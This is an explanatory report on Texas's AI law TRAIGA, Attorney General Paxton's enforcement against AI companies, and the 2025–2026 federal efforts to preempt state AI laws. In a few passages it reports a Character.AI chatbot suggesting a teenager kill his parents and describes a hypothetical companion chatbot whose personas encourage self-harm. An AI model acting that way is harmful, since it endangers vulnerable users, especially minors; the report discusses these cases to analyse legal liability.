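# The Texas Attorney General's AI enforcement and the federal fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

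## What Texas could enforce against AI companies by mid-2025

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans a short list of uses of artificial intelligence and gives the Texas attorney general almost sole power to enforce the bans. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, was already pursuing AI companies under older consumer protection and privacy laws. While Texas legislators were finishing the act, Congress was debating whether to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against such laws. How much a federal measure would limit Texas depended on which of Paxton's powers it covered.

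A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, whose consumer protection staff investigate businesses and sue them in the state's name. Before suing, they can send a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. Congress can take away such powers through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A federal measure aimed only at AI-specific laws, which apply to a product because it uses AI, would block TRAIGA. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, such as a ban on deceptive advertising that covers chatbots and used cars in the same way.

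### Paxton's cases before TRAIGA

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), part of the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, has outlawed false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade or commerce, including advertising, since 1973. It lists 34 examples, from rolled-back odometers to pyramid schemes, and none of them concerns AI.

Paxton applied the DTPA to generative AI in September 2024, in a case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. Hallucinations are false or misleading outputs from a generative model, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton's investigators concluded that this figure was likely inaccurate and might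 have deceived the hospitals.

Pieces agreed to disclose its accuracy metrics clearly, warn customers of known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, and make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or reliability. These duties run through 2029, with periodic state monitoring (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

The result was more modest than the press release suggested. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate, and pointed out that it had paid no penalty and that the agreement never mentions safety. Pieces also said the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The lack of a standard matters because the advertised rate counted only "severe" hallucinations, on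 a scale Pieces had built itself. The parties signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, so no court tested the rate. Under the DTPA, such an assurance is not an admission, but breaking its terms is prima facie evidence of a violation. Paxton got a promise he could enforce, but no ruling on when a hallucination rate becomes deceptive. Still, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* pointed out to health technology companies, the case showed that a state could act against an AI company without an AI-specific law.

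Paxton relied on privacy statutes instead when he opened investigations in December 2024 into Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, and fourteen other companies. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram, Discord* (2024) cited the SCOPE Act, which restricts what online services may do with minors' data, and the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. The office argued that both laws extend to how minors interact with AI products. The Record's *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* noted that a Character.AI chatbot had suggested that a teenager kill his parents. That is not obviously a privacy problem, so Paxton was stretching the statutes he had.

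In February 2025 Paxton announced an investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (2025) accused the company of violating the same data privacy act. Paxton sent civil investigative demands to Google and Apple for their analyses of the DeepSeek app and the paperwork DeepSeek had given them. He was also investigating DeepSeek's claim that its model rivaled OpenAI's o1.

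### From House Bill 1709 to House Bill 149

Meanwhile, the legislature was considering a much broader law. State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Southlake Republican, filed House Bill 1709 just before Christmas 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the bill would ban some uses of AI and impose heavy compliance duties on anyone developing or deploying a "high-risk" system, meaning one that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision about a person. Capriglione took the framework from a bipartisan, multistate working group of legislators who wanted to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Colorado had passed the first such law in 2024.

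Free-market and libertarian groups attacked the bill as a "blue-state model". Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports that the new Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI and its warnings about a race with China strengthened their criticism. Capriglione defended the bill in February, citing algorithmic bias and censorship as valid reasons to demand accountability, but scrapped it in March. The director of the legislature's technology caucus attributed the decision to "stakeholder input". *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, from the advocacy group TCAI, attributes it to the tech lobby and the change of president. Both explanations could be true, and nothing in the public record shows which mattered more.

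The replacement, House Bill 149, kept the name and dropped most of the machinery. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) compared the two versions:

- Private companies no longer had to assess the impact of high-risk systems, and the category itself disappeared.
- The duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI shrank from all developers and deployers of high-risk systems to government agencies.
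- The bans on social scoring and on identifying people through biometric data shrank to government bodies as well.
- A new state AI council lost its power to make rules.

Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who had criticized the first bill, called the second a "sensible course correction". Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University called it "far more minimalist".

Legislators then trimmed the bill further by removing three provisions. As Capriglione introduced it, *H.B. No. 149* barred online platforms from using AI to suppress users' political speech, gave consumers a right to appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare or rights, and included a one-sentence ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices. Removing that ban left deception by AI companies to the DTPA, which applies whether or not AI is involved, so a narrow federal preemption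 of state AI laws would not affect it.

The House passed the bill 146–3 in April, the Senate passed it 31–0 on May 23, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 121–17 on May 30, according to the enrolled (final) copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* reported that the final vote came under the threat that Congress would block enforcement of such laws for a decade. In his signing message, filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what the final federal law would be. If it did prohibit state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to protect the state's federal funding. Texans elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so such an instruction might not have bound Paxton.

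### What TRAIGA prohibits

TRAIGA covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. Its bans are narrower than that coverage suggests, mostly because the attorney general has to prove intent.

| Prohibited use | Whom the ban covers | Required intent |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Any developer or deployer | The system "intentionally aims" at this |
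| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Any developer or deployer | "Sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Any developer or deployer, with carve-outs for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Any developer or distributor | "Sole intent" |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | Any developer or distributor | Intentional development or distribution |
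| Social scoring | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying individuals from biometric data or scraped images without consent, where this infringes their rights | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person |

"Sole intent" is the hardest of these standards to meet. The developer of a general-purpose image generator that many people use to make illegal deepfakes would probably escape liability because the tool has other purposes. The enrolled version omits the instruction in Capriglione's March text for courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when judging a system's purpose.

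Under TRAIGA, a disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group, "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent to discriminate. If a hiring tool rejected applicants over 50 at twice the rate of younger ones, that statistic could support a case, but Paxton would also need evidence that the developer or the employer wanted the result, such as an email asking for younger hires. House Bill 1709 would have required companies to look for such disparities in advance, but TRAIGA does not.

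A few duties do not depend on intent. Government agencies must tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI, even when that is obvious, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A violation of Texas's older biometric privacy law, which applies to private companies, also counts as a violation of TRAIGA.

### How the attorney general enforces it

The Texas Legislature gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce these provisions, and private citizens cannot sue under them. The one exception is that state licensing agencies may suspend or revoke a license, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a finding that the license holder violated TRAIGA and a recommendation from the attorney general. The act also preempts all local rules on the use of AI, just as Congress was threatening to preempt state AI laws.

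Under TRAIGA, the attorney general's office may issue a civil investigative demand only after a consumer submits a complaint through a form on its website. The demand may seek a high-level description of the AI system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. The act gave the office until September 1, 2026, to put the form online, eight months after the bans took effect. If Paxton had used all of that time, he could not have issued a demand under TRAIGA during those eight months. The DTPA doesn't require a complaint, only a belief that someone holds documents relevant to a possible violation.

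If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated TRAIGA, he must notify it in writing and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies cannot be sued.

The law's defenses are generous and oddly drafted. A defendant is not liable when someone else misuses its system, or when it discovers the violation itself through user feedback, testing (including red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), or following state agency guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the generative AI risk profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, or with another recognized framework. Following the NIST profile is not a defense unless the company also found the violation. The March bill also required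 the defendant to cure the violation, but the enrolled text does not, and a court may have to decide whether legislators intended that. The law also creates a rebuttable presumption that a defendant used reasonable care, though its effect is unclear because the main bans depend on intent.

TRAIGA also created a sandbox, a program that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual state licenses. The attorney general may not pursue participants for breaking rules that the program waives. The program cannot waive the bans in the table, so the attorney general could still pursue a participant that built a chatbot to encourage suicide.

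### One chatbot firm under both laws

A hypothetical firm sells a companion chatbot to 400 subscribers in Texas. It advertises the bot as "tested by child psychologists and safe for teenagers", but no psychologist has tested it. Three of the bot's personas have encouraged users to hurt themselves.

Under TRAIGA, Paxton would have to prove that the firm developed or deployed the bot in a manner that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. Carelessness would not be enough. Even a firm that knew its bot sometimes encouraged self-harm, and left it running because users stayed online longer, could argue that its aim was engagement. If users had coaxed the bot into encouraging self-harm, the firm could invoke the misuse defense.

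The DTPA case concerns the advertisement. The statute makes it deceptive to represent that a product has characteristics it lacks, and does not require intent for that violation. King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026) quotes the test courts use, which is whether a claim has the "capacity to deceive an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person". The state does not have to show that anyone was deceived or harmed. Paxton would need the advertisement and proof that the tests never happened. He would normally have to contact the firm seven days before suing, but pulling the advertisement in that week would not end the case.

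The penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. TRAIGA has no rule for whether three personas count as one violation or three, and the DTPA has no rule for whether an advertisement that sold 400 subscriptions counts as one violation or 400. The table assumes three violations under TRAIGA and shows both counts for the DTPA.

| Scenario | Calculation | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA, firm cures within 60 days | No lawsuit | $0 |
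| TRAIGA, three curable violations left uncured | 3 × $10,000–$12,000 | $30,000–$36,000 |
| TRAIGA, three uncurable violations | 3 × $80,000–$200,000 | $240,000–$600,000 |
| TRAIGA, one violation continuing for 30 days | 30 × $2,000–$40,000 | $60,000–$1.2 million |
| DTPA, the advertisement as one violation | 1 × up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| DTPA, each subscription as a violation | 400 × up to $10,000 | Up to $4 million |

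TRAIGA sets minimum penalties, which the DTPA does not, and the court decides which violations are uncurable. But the older DTPA can lead to a larger total penalty, its violations are easier to prove, and it gives companies no right to cure them. A judge or jury setting a DTPA penalty must weigh the seriousness of the violation, the firm's history and whether it knew it was breaking the law, so $4 million is the maximum, and the actual penalty would probably be lower.

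The DTPA is limited because it requires deception. If a firm advertised nothing about safety and hid nothing it knew, Paxton would have little basis for a DTPA case, however dangerous its chatbot was. TRAIGA was written for cases like a firm quietly building a chatbot to push people toward self-harm, and preemption of AI-specific laws would have prevented him from pursuing them.

Paxton could plead both statutes against the firm in the example, since the DTPA's remedies add to those in other laws. He would have to prove each claim separately, because violating another statute does not by itself violate the DTPA. The DTPA also bars recovering "both damages and penalties" under it and another law for the same act, so the firm would presumably argue that the advertisement and the personas were one course of conduct, and Paxton would argue that they were two.

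## The ten-year moratorium in Congress, May to July 2025

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported the vote as 215–214. The ban, usually called the moratorium, was one section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of President Trump's domestic agenda. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

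Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, then rewrote the moratorium to keep it in the bill. According to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), he had already planned an AI proposal modeled on the internet tax moratorium that President Clinton signed in 1998. Congress repeatedly extended that moratorium and made it permanent in 2016.

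| Version | Length | States bound | Treatment of general laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | All | Exempt if they treat comparable non-AI systems "in the same manner" |
| Cruz's first text, June 5 | 10 years | Disputed | Exempt if "generally applicable" |
| Cruz's revision, June 25 | 10 years | Those taking part of a new $500 million fund | Exempt if "tech-neutral", in his committee's description |
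| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 29 | 5 years | Those taking part of the new fund | Exempt if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

### The House ban

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the House text, which would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. That definition would probably have covered an ordinary credit score, which most people wouldn't call AI.

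Under this version, Texas could not have enforced TRAIGA's bans until July 2035, ten years after Trump signed the budget bill. The House exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, but TRAIGA's penalties are civil. Prosecutors could still have charged someone with using AI to make child sexual abuse material, but Paxton could not have used TRAIGA to sue a company that built an AI tool for that purpose. TRAIGA's sandbox would probably have survived, because waiving a license requirement isn't enforcement. It is less clear whether Texas could have held its own agencies to the ban on social scoring, because the text made no exception for a state's own use of AI.

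A DTPA case like the one against Pieces looked safer. The law firm Kelley Drye wrote in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* that the ban was apparently not intended to affect neutral laws, such as those against deceptive practices. The DTPA would have applied the same way if Pieces had sold conventional software and advertised a false error rate.

The exemption's wording was open to dispute, though, because the House joined its conditions with "and". Read literally, the text exempted a law only if its primary purpose and effect was to help AI deployment and it also imposed no substantive requirements on AI except under federal or generally applicable law. The DTPA exists to protect consumers, so it would have failed the condition about purpose. Texas would have answered that the DTPA does not regulate AI and so needs no exemption. That is probably the better reading,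 but it makes the exemption for generally applicable laws redundant, and courts usually avoid readings that do that.

A company required to disclose accuracy metrics, as Pieces was under its settlement, could also have argued that Texas was not treating AI and conventional software "in the same manner", because nobody asks makers of conventional software for a hallucination rate. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) predicted disputes, and likely litigation, over "a plethora of state laws".

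### The attorneys general's letter of May 16

Six days before the House vote, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the ban in a letter sent through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). According to Kelley Drye's summary of the letter, they called the ban "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms associated with AI" and warned that it endangered hundreds of existing and pending laws.

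They also argued that the ban could reach general privacy laws. Some of those laws let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions or require companies to assess the risks of profiling people, and a court could treat these provisions as rules for automated decision systems. A footnote cites Texas's privacy act, which Paxton was then using to investigate Character.AI and DeepSeek.

The signatories were open to federal AI rules. They cited an earlier bipartisan letter recommending a federal framework for "high risk" systems, with strong transparency requirements and concurrent enforcement by state attorneys general and federal agencies. The House ban would have taken away their state AI rules without giving them federal ones to enforce.

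Texas did not sign, and Paxton appears to have made no public statement on the moratorium in those months. His missing signature is poor evidence that he supported it. Two other possible explanations, both guesses, are that he objected to the framework for high-risk systems, an approach Texas legislators had dropped two months earlier, and that he wanted to avoid opposing Trump's bill while running in a Republican primary for the US Senate.

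### A patchwork of state laws

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that companies cannot build products around 50 different sets of rules. Cruz's committee warned of an "unworkable patchwork" in a one-page summary quoted in Government Technology's *Ted Cruz Moves to Stop Texas, Other States From Regulating AI*, and objected to any single state setting rules for the whole country. Thierer later expanded on this argument in testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. More than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York, and he expected companies everywhere to end up following the rules of whichever large state was strictest. Counts of pending bills overstate the burden, because many bills, such as House Bill 1709, never become law.

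*A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, from the lobby group American Innovators Network, argued that state AI laws hurt small companies most. A large company can put hundreds of lawyers on compliance, while a single state's law may keep a startup out of the market. This objection is stronger against Colorado's law, or House Bill 1709 with its impact assessments, than against TRAIGA, whose bans mostly require proof of intent and demand little paperwork. Supporters also cited competition with China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, told The Texas Tribune that a fractured system "will only slow us down".

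Opponents mainly replied that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by The Dallas Express (2025) that the bill created "a single national standard for AI", but the moratorium contained no standard and no deadline for writing one. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a rebuttal to Thierer and another critic of state regulation, argued that a comprehensive federal law was unlikely and that people would go unprotected in the meantime. Congress had debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, which supports that view.

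In a June 23 letter, six Democratic attorneys general, including California's, argued that concern about a patchwork of state laws was overstated because states regularly build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). The history of TRAIGA gives some support to both sides. Capriglione's first bill followed a shared multistate model, but Texas abandoned that model, leaving companies with very different laws in Texas and Colorado.

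### Cruz ties the ban to broadband money

Cruz needed to give the House ban a real budgetary purpose, because the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions without one out of reconciliation bills. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. So on June 5 Cruz attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which had $42.45 billion to extend internet service. He added $500 million to the program and also allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure.

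His text, printed in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), denied BEAD money to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. It was unclear whether a state could avoid the moratorium by refusing the money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that it could not, because the moratorium clause did not refer to funding. The clause provided that no "eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state, could enforce its AI laws for ten years. On that reading, Texas could not have enforced TRAIGA during that period even if it had refused the money.

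This version also dropped the exception for criminal penalties, which exposed AI-specific criminal laws as well as TRAIGA to the moratorium. It threatened the DTPA slightly less, because Texas would no longer have had to show that it treated comparable non-AI systems in the same manner, only that the law was "generally applicable". The problematic "and" between the exemptions remained.

By June 23 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had approved a revised version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause", as Axios (2025) reported. Cruz's committee released the updated text two days later. The pause now covered only states that accepted part of the new $500 million, so Texas could have kept TRAIGA by declining the money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described the program as optional and said it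 would not affect tech-neutral laws such as those for consumer protection.

That choice would have looked easy if only the new money had been at stake. Texas would have received about $37 million if the Commerce Department had divided the new fund in the same proportions as BEAD, after setting aside $25 million to negotiate bulk purchasing agreements. But Texas was also due $3.3 billion from BEAD itself, the largest share of any state.

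But a state that took the new money might also have put its earlier funding at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed in *The AI Moratorium* to a clause that let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the pause. The clause did not limit these to the new $500 million. If Texas had accepted its $37 million and Paxton had then sued under TRAIGA, the department could have tried to take back all $3.3 billion. Abbott had promised to protect the state's federal funding, so a threat of that size would have put him at odds with any attorney general who wanted to sue.

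Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the AI conditions could reach even states that refused the new fund. The department could withdraw their existing grants for other reasons and attach the conditions when it awarded the money again. Bullock and Arnold thought this possible. The wording that reached the Senate floor gives this reading little support, because it attached the conditions only to the new $500 million, but a state with billions at stake might not have wanted to test the point in court.

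AI companies could probably have enforced the pause as well. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explained how. If Texas had taken the money and Paxton had sued a California chatbot company under TRAIGA, the company could have moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it because Texas was no longer allowed to enforce that law. A company that expected a lawsuit could have gone to court first.

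They cited *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case that the Texas attorney general's office lost. Dan Morales, one of Paxton's predecessors, wanted to use general consumer protection law against misleading airline fare advertisements. The airlines sued, and the Court held that a federal statute deregulating the industry blocked him, even though the state law was not specific to airlines. That statute preempted any state law "relating to" fares, which is broader than "regulating" AI, and unlike Cruz's version, it had no exemption for general laws. A company in Pieces's position could still have used the case as a precedent.

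### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium partly because of the ELVIS Act, her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the full text of that version, listed kinds of generally applicable law that states could still enforce, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. To qualify, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

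The compromise was better for the DTPA because it named deceptive practices laws and used "or" in place of the "and" that had seemed to require every exempt law to promote AI. But its burden test gave companies a new argument. Cruz's earlier texts mainly required Texas to show that the DTPA was a general law. A company could now concede that and still argue that the law weighed too heavily on AI in its own case.

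In a case like Pieces, the claim that a company had advertised a false error rate would probably have passed the test, since having to stop publishing a false number is hardly an undue burden. The duty to disclose accuracy metrics is less certain. Pieces had complained that the industry lacked a standard, and a court might have agreed that such disclosure burdens AI companies more than others. The five years would have covered the rest of the settlement's term.

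TRAIGA would have been little better protected than before. If Texas had taken the money, Paxton would have had to wait until July 2030 to enforce the bans on AI that encourages self-harm or discriminates. The bans on producing child sexual abuse material, and on chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations, concerned subjects on the protected list, but they might not have qualified. The list gave examples of generally applicable laws, and TRAIGA applies only to AI, so its burden falls entirely on AI developers and distributors.

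The ELVIS Act had the same problem. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that a comma before the burden test suggested that the test applied to everything on the list, and that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely have lost their protection. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that general laws, including those on deceptive practices, had always been exempt and that the list merely named some of them. That argument is reassuring about the DTPA but offers little reassurance about laws written specifically for AI.

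### Texas Republicans against Cruz

Cruz faced opposition from legislators who had just passed TRAIGA. By early June its sponsor, Capriglione, was among a bipartisan group of legislators from Texas, Virginia and Utah fighting the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). That same week, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent wrote to Congress to oppose it. The Texas Tribune reported that John Cornyn, the other US senator from Texas, was also concerned about what would happen to TRAIGA, but doubted that Congress could write AI rules that kept up with the technology.

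State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican who was married to the attorney general, was the most outspoken. She called the provision "federal overreach" in late June, and on June 30 she wrote to Cruz and Cornyn asking them to remove it. She warned that if the bill passed with the moratorium, the state's work on child pornography, data privacy, discrimination and Big Tech would be "rendered moot". She cited TRAIGA's bans on social scoring and on encouraging self-harm, and argued that Congress would violate states' rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

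Her warning was largely right about TRAIGA but too broad about other state laws. By June 30, the moratorium would have applied to Texas only if the state took the new money, and much of the state's general privacy law would probably have stayed enforceable. Her concern about child pornography was reasonable, because Cruz had dropped the House's exception for criminal laws and it was doubtful whether the compromise protected AI-specific laws on the subject. The Dallas Express noted that her husband, Ken Paxton, was running against Cornyn, but her letter did not mention the race and is not evidence of his view of the moratorium.

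### The 99–1 vote

The compromise lasted about a day. Child safety groups, unions and allies of Trump such as Steve Bannon attacked the burden test, and Blackburn withdrew her support late on Monday, June 30. Cruz then told the Senate that the deal would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "terrific". The Congressional Record (2025) shows him blaming "outside interests", including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and the head of a teachers' union. He did not mention Republican opponents, though a majority of Republican governors, led by Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, had also opposed the moratorium, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

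Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate remove the whole section by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn, who with Cantwell had sponsored the amendment to remove it, asked for a roll call. She told the Senate that it had passed no online privacy law and no law against AI imitations of performers, while the states had acted. The amendment carried 99–1 in the overnight session, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, as The Dallas Express (2025) reported.

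The count greatly overstates the opposition to preemption, since the provision's main sponsor had already given up. A few days earlier, the vote had looked close. The Texas Tribune had named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the most ardent Republican opponents, and those four plus all 47 Democrats would have made 51 votes. Without Blackburn, they would have needed another Republican, so Cruz may have been right that his compromise would have passed if she had kept supporting it.

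## The executive order against state AI laws, November 2025 to spring 2026

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time by adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so members often attach proposals that might fail on their own. Trump backed the attempt on November 18 and called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones. Both Republicans and Democrats objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructs federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

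### Letters from attorneys general and Texas senators

On November 25, while Congress was still working on the defense bill, the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general asking them to reject any new moratorium on state AI laws. The attorneys general cited AI scams and harmful conversations between AI systems and users, especially children and older people.

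Paxton signed neither the November letter nor the May letter from 40 attorneys general. Thirty-four jurisdictions signed both. Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia signed only in May, and Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands signed only in November.

State Senator Angela Paxton had published her own letter to Cruz and Cornyn a day earlier. Eight other Republicans and seven Democrats joined her, for a total of 16 signatures in the 31-seat state Senate. According to The Texas Tribune, they repeated the warning from her June letter and called the Texas protections "reasonable and appropriate".

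Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* answered the senators by citing TRAIGA as the reason for a pause. The group, which favors limited government, cited official estimates that the act would cost the state $24.9 million through 2027 and $10.2 million a year afterwards. The estimates include the cost of 20 new state employees and $4 million a year for the attorney general to hire outside machine learning experts.

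Those costs fall on taxpayers and are a poor measure of the burden on companies. About $3 million a year goes to the sandbox, which exists to relax rules, and related audits. The group also objected to "heavy documentation requirements" on developers, but these are hard to find in the enrolled act. A company mostly has to document its system when it answers a civil investigative demand or cures a violation. The comparison with Colorado is also weak because Texas legislators had dropped Colorado's model in March.

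### What Trump ordered

The official text is in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its operative sections give these instructions:

| Section | Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US attorney general | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
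| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Deny some BEAD money to states with those laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws | March 11, 2026 |
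| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend a federal statute that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

In Section 1, Trump justified these measures by again complaining that state laws form a patchwork, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some force "ideological bias" into models. He named one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". Section 2 sets the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and agencies are supposed to judge state laws against that goal.

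The order does not define "onerous". Commerce must at least identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information, but it can decide which other laws count as onerous. It may also list state laws that promote innovation.

Under Section 5(b), an agency could ask a state that already has an offending law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.

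Section 8 contains the order's only exceptions. The advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They can add other topics to this list. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) and The Texas Tribune both treat child safety as a general exception to the preemption effort. But Section 8 limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress, and nothing in the order stops Commerce from listing a child safety law or the task force from challenging one. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but the order does not include that promise.

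### Why the order did not block TRAIGA

An executive order instructs the president's own officials and cannot preempt state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it that power. Section 9 of this order also denies anyone a right to enforce it in court, so a chatbot company that Paxton sued under TRAIGA could not have used it as a defense. State Senator Carol Alvarado, who chairs the Texas Senate's Democratic caucus, similarly argued to The Texas Tribune that only Congress can preempt state law.

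To stop Texas, the Justice Department would have had to persuade a judge that TRAIGA was already unlawful. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expected the task force to rely on two theories named in the order: the dormant commerce clause and preemption by existing federal regulations.

The dormant commerce clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. TRAIGA treats a developer in Austin and one in San Francisco the same way, so the department would have had to show an excessive burden, which is difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost.

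The other theory requires an existing federal rule that conflicts with TRAIGA, and there was no general federal AI regulation. The order also mentions the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to make companies speak. That limit is a better argument against laws that require public reports on AI systems than against a law that bans intentional misconduct.

### TRAIGA and Colorado's law compared

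A hiring tool might unintentionally reject older applicants more often than younger ones. Colorado's original act required developers and employers to guard against such disparities. On Trump's theory, a developer who adjusted the scores to comply would be altering a truthful output. That assumes the original scores were accurate, but a disparity can be a sign that they weren't. In Texas, the developer could leave the scores alone because TRAIGA requires intent to discriminate. TRAIGA also does not require private companies to conduct the impact assessments, or to give most of the consumer notices, that ZwillGen listed among the order's likely targets.

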